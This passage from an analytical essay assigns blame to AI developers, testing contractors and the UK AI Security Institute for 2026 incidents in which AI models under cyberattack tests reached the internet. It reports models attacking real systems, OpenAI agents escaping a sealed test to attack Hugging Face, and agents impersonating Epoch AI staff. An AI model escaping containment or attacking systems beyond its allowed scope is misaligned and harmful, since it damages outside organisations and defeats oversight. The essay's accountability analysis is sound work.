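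Anthropic's July report was also too reassuring. It judged that the cases were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. Anthropic withdrew that judgment in September, after a longer study found that the models tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet, and that one of them still took harmful steps when researchers made those signs clearer. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too much on the models' written reasoning. A developer who read only the July report might have concluded that a sealed test would solve the problem. Anthropic was right to publish early, but it could have done so without committing itself on the cause, as Semmelweis should have done in 1848.

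OpenAI's statement of 21 July was the most useful of all, judging by what followed. The company also reported its case with Irregular six days after hearing of it. But California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and would not give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If that is true, OpenAI was open about the attack that Hugging Face had already made public and much less open about the rest.

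Meta took about a week to release a statement. The statement gave other developers little information about the fault that Anthropic hadn't already provided, but it did show that the fault had affected another company.

Google took about seven weeks to confirm its cases, and did so only when the press had them. The delay probably put nobody at further risk from this fault, because Irregular had repaired it and told its clients. But it left the public and lawmakers with incomplete information while they were debating how to respond to the incidents. Google's model had entered the systems of three organisations, and the seriousness of the failure depends mostly on when they were told. Irregular says it made sure affected parties heard. If they heard in July, Google was less than candid with the public, but if they had to wait until September, Google left them exposed for seven weeks, which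 is much worse.

Irregular told its clients within a few days of hearing from Anthropic, but it was less helpful to everyone else. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that on 7 August the company declined to say whether the fault had affected any other clients. A contractor owes its clients some confidentiality, and with so few large developers, even the number of affected clients might have identified Google. But Irregular also timed its own account to follow the comments of "all relevant customers", which lets the slowest client decide when other people learn about a danger. Other companies that run such tests most needed a full account. Irregular promised them a white paper on safe practice, but in early November Bloomberg reported that Lahav had still disclosed few technical details of what went wrong.

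### What the companies knew as a whole

Anthropic had the record of the January break-in for about seven months before noticing it. The July search missed it because it overlooked a set of runs with internet access, which staff found only in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Before July, Anthropic was negligent rather than reckless, because it had the record but didn't know what it showed.

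Other clients may find it harder to learn what happened in their own tests. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests that anyone who buys such a test should ask whether the contractor could tell them, months later, if their runs had used a faulty configuration. A contractor that keeps no record of the configurations it used couldn't answer, and would be at fault. So would any client that still fails to ask, now that the problem is well known.

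What the organisation knew matters most in the case of OpenAI and the Hugging Face attack. Bonta alleges, in CBS News' paraphrase, that OpenAI "ignored or missed" earlier signs that its agents were escaping from tests. Ignoring them would have been reckless, while missing them would have been negligent at most. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the advisory firm IANS, finds evidence of missed signs in OpenAI's own report. METR (2026) examined the agents' behaviour from 26 June, more than two weeks before the attack. OpenAI's own investigation process was outside the scope of METR's inquiry, so the inquiry is a better guide to what the agents did than to which staff noticed.

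OpenAI reportedly told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed attacks, and that no court has ruled on any of the allegations. The dates matter more than the number. According to the complaint, OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June. If somebody who could have stopped the tests knew about this before 11 July and let them continue, OpenAI was in Ada's position. If an alert went to a team that never opened it, OpenAI was in Ben's. If OpenAI found the June case only by searching its records after the Hugging Face attack, the case gave it no warning at the time, and the remaining question is whether it should have searched sooner.

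### Tests that began after the first disclosure

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a similar test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's first statement. It deliberately gave the models internet access so they could work as a real attacker would. Its instructions specified which networks the models could attack, but not how they could use the internet. AISI identified 19 events that went beyond the test. OpenAI reports that two involved one of its models and the rest involved another developer's. That developer was evidently Anthropic, which mentions an AISI incident with one of its models in its September report.

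UK AISI was much quicker than Irregular and Anthropic to notice a problem. Its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, whereas Anthropic's January case had gone unnoticed for months. But AISI had less excuse for leaving the rules unclear. It had already measured how well one of these models could carry out long cyberattacks, and OpenAI had just announced that the same model had taken part in a real one. AISI may not have had time to redesign the test in the four days after that announcement, but it could have postponed it. AISI accepts that its design choices contributed to some degree, and it warned GitHub, the software platform that the models had misused, before publishing its account.

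By 24 July, Anthropic had found that its models would attack real systems within their reach. A warning to everyone then testing those models might have arrived before AISI started. If Anthropic sent one, AISI's decision to go ahead is harder to excuse. If it didn't, it missed a chance to help, although a day's hesitation over such a new finding is easy to understand.

A later case came in October. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in an evaluation involving a company called Trajectory Labs. Agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and impersonated its staff, but they got no private data. This was far less harmful than the spring break-ins. Yet if the cause was another open connection that nobody had checked, whoever was responsible deserves more blame than Irregular does, because by October everyone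 who ran such tests had read about the earlier cases. Trajectory Labs would have a better excuse, despite the later date, if it had set firm limits and the agents got around them in a way no careful tester would have expected.

### If nobody can predict the models, is anyone to blame?

In "The responsibility gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers of a machine that learns can't always predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame them for its actions. Blaming the machine makes no sense either, so no one can answer for the harm.

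The incidents give this objection some support. Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not reveal misbehaviour this serious, and it could find no single cause in the training. Lahav told The Indian Express that the models had made matters worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. In the same article, Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, compares testing AI models to Marie Curie handling radium with her bare hands.

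But people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the event. Someone who smokes in the shed where he keeps fireworks can't tell which rocket will go off or whose roof it will hit, but he is still to blame for the damage. The developers knew that their models might attack whatever they could reach, because the models' task in the tests was to attack. They also meant to keep the models off the internet, which would have been pointless if they had seen no danger in giving them access. Curie's example supports caution too, because a person who knows that she doesn't understand a substance has a reason to wear gloves.

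The behaviour was also less surprising than it first seemed. Anthropic had described milder forms of it in earlier reports on its models. When it rebuilt part of one incident as a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, so the original attack was hardly a rare accident. Anthropic had never run a test of that sort before release. Two newer models did the same roughly 30 per cent of the time. If that rate held for a real test with an open connection, and the runs were independent, ten runs would have a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one such action. The rate could well be different outside a simulation, but a developer that has seen these figures can no longer say it had no idea that such an action might occur.

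The objection has more force for the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI had tried to seal that test and its agents got out anyway. If its precautions were as good as anyone could reasonably have asked for in July, OpenAI has an excuse for the escape. It would still need a separate excuse for the attack that followed, because it didn't have to predict what its agents would do in order to watch them and switch them off. According to the complaint, about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted two and a half days. OpenAI says that its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, but Hugging Face had already begun to contain it by the time the two companies spoke.

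In most of these cases, then, there is no gap, because people chose to run systems they couldn't fully predict, and we can judge how well they prepared for surprises. A gap could arise only where they prepared well and the system still caused harm, and then perhaps nobody deserves blame, as with Cy.

### Verdicts on the public facts

None of the companies has named the person who left the connection open. Lahav calls the incident human error, which it probably was, but one mistake should not be enough to connect an attacking model to the internet. The people who arranged the tests without a second check are more to blame than an engineer who got one setting wrong under a three-day deadline.

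Anthropic writes that it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture". A blameless postmortem looks for causes without punishing staff, so that they can speak freely. This is a sensible way to treat the engineers, but outsiders don't have to treat the company the same way. The organisations its models broke into are entitled to ask whether it took enough care.

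The verdicts in the table are about organisations. They rest largely on what the companies have chosen to disclose, so each could change.

| Organisation | Verdict | More to blame if | Less to blame if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Negligent, because sealing the tests was its job and a quick check would have exposed the fault | Someone noticed the open connection and let the tests continue | A client asked for internet access and failed to say which tests should not have it |
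| Anthropic | Negligent for not checking the connection or its own records, but deserves credit for searching unprompted and telling others | Staff had seen signs of outside access before July and did nothing | Irregular had assured it, after a proper check, that the tests were sealed |
| OpenAI (Irregular's test), Meta and Google | Probably negligent, for the same lack of checking; Google also to blame for its slow disclosure | They never asked how Irregular sealed its tests, or left victims uninformed | They had examined Irregular's methods and found them sound |
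| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | Probably negligent in how it monitored its agents; whether it was reckless depends on what staff knew before 11 July | People who could have stopped the tests knew of earlier escapes | The earlier cases came to light only afterwards, and its precautions were as good as anyone could reasonably have asked for |
| AISI | Mildly negligent for unclear limits, but quick to notice and stop the activity | Anthropic had warned it before the test began | Clearer instructions would have made no difference to the models |

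In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get access to some of the company's internal models, monitoring systems and technical documents, and to its researchers. METR also has wide access to records and staff for its investigation of Anthropic's four cases. If these evaluators are allowed to ask who saw which alert and when, their reports could show whether several of the conditions in the table were met.
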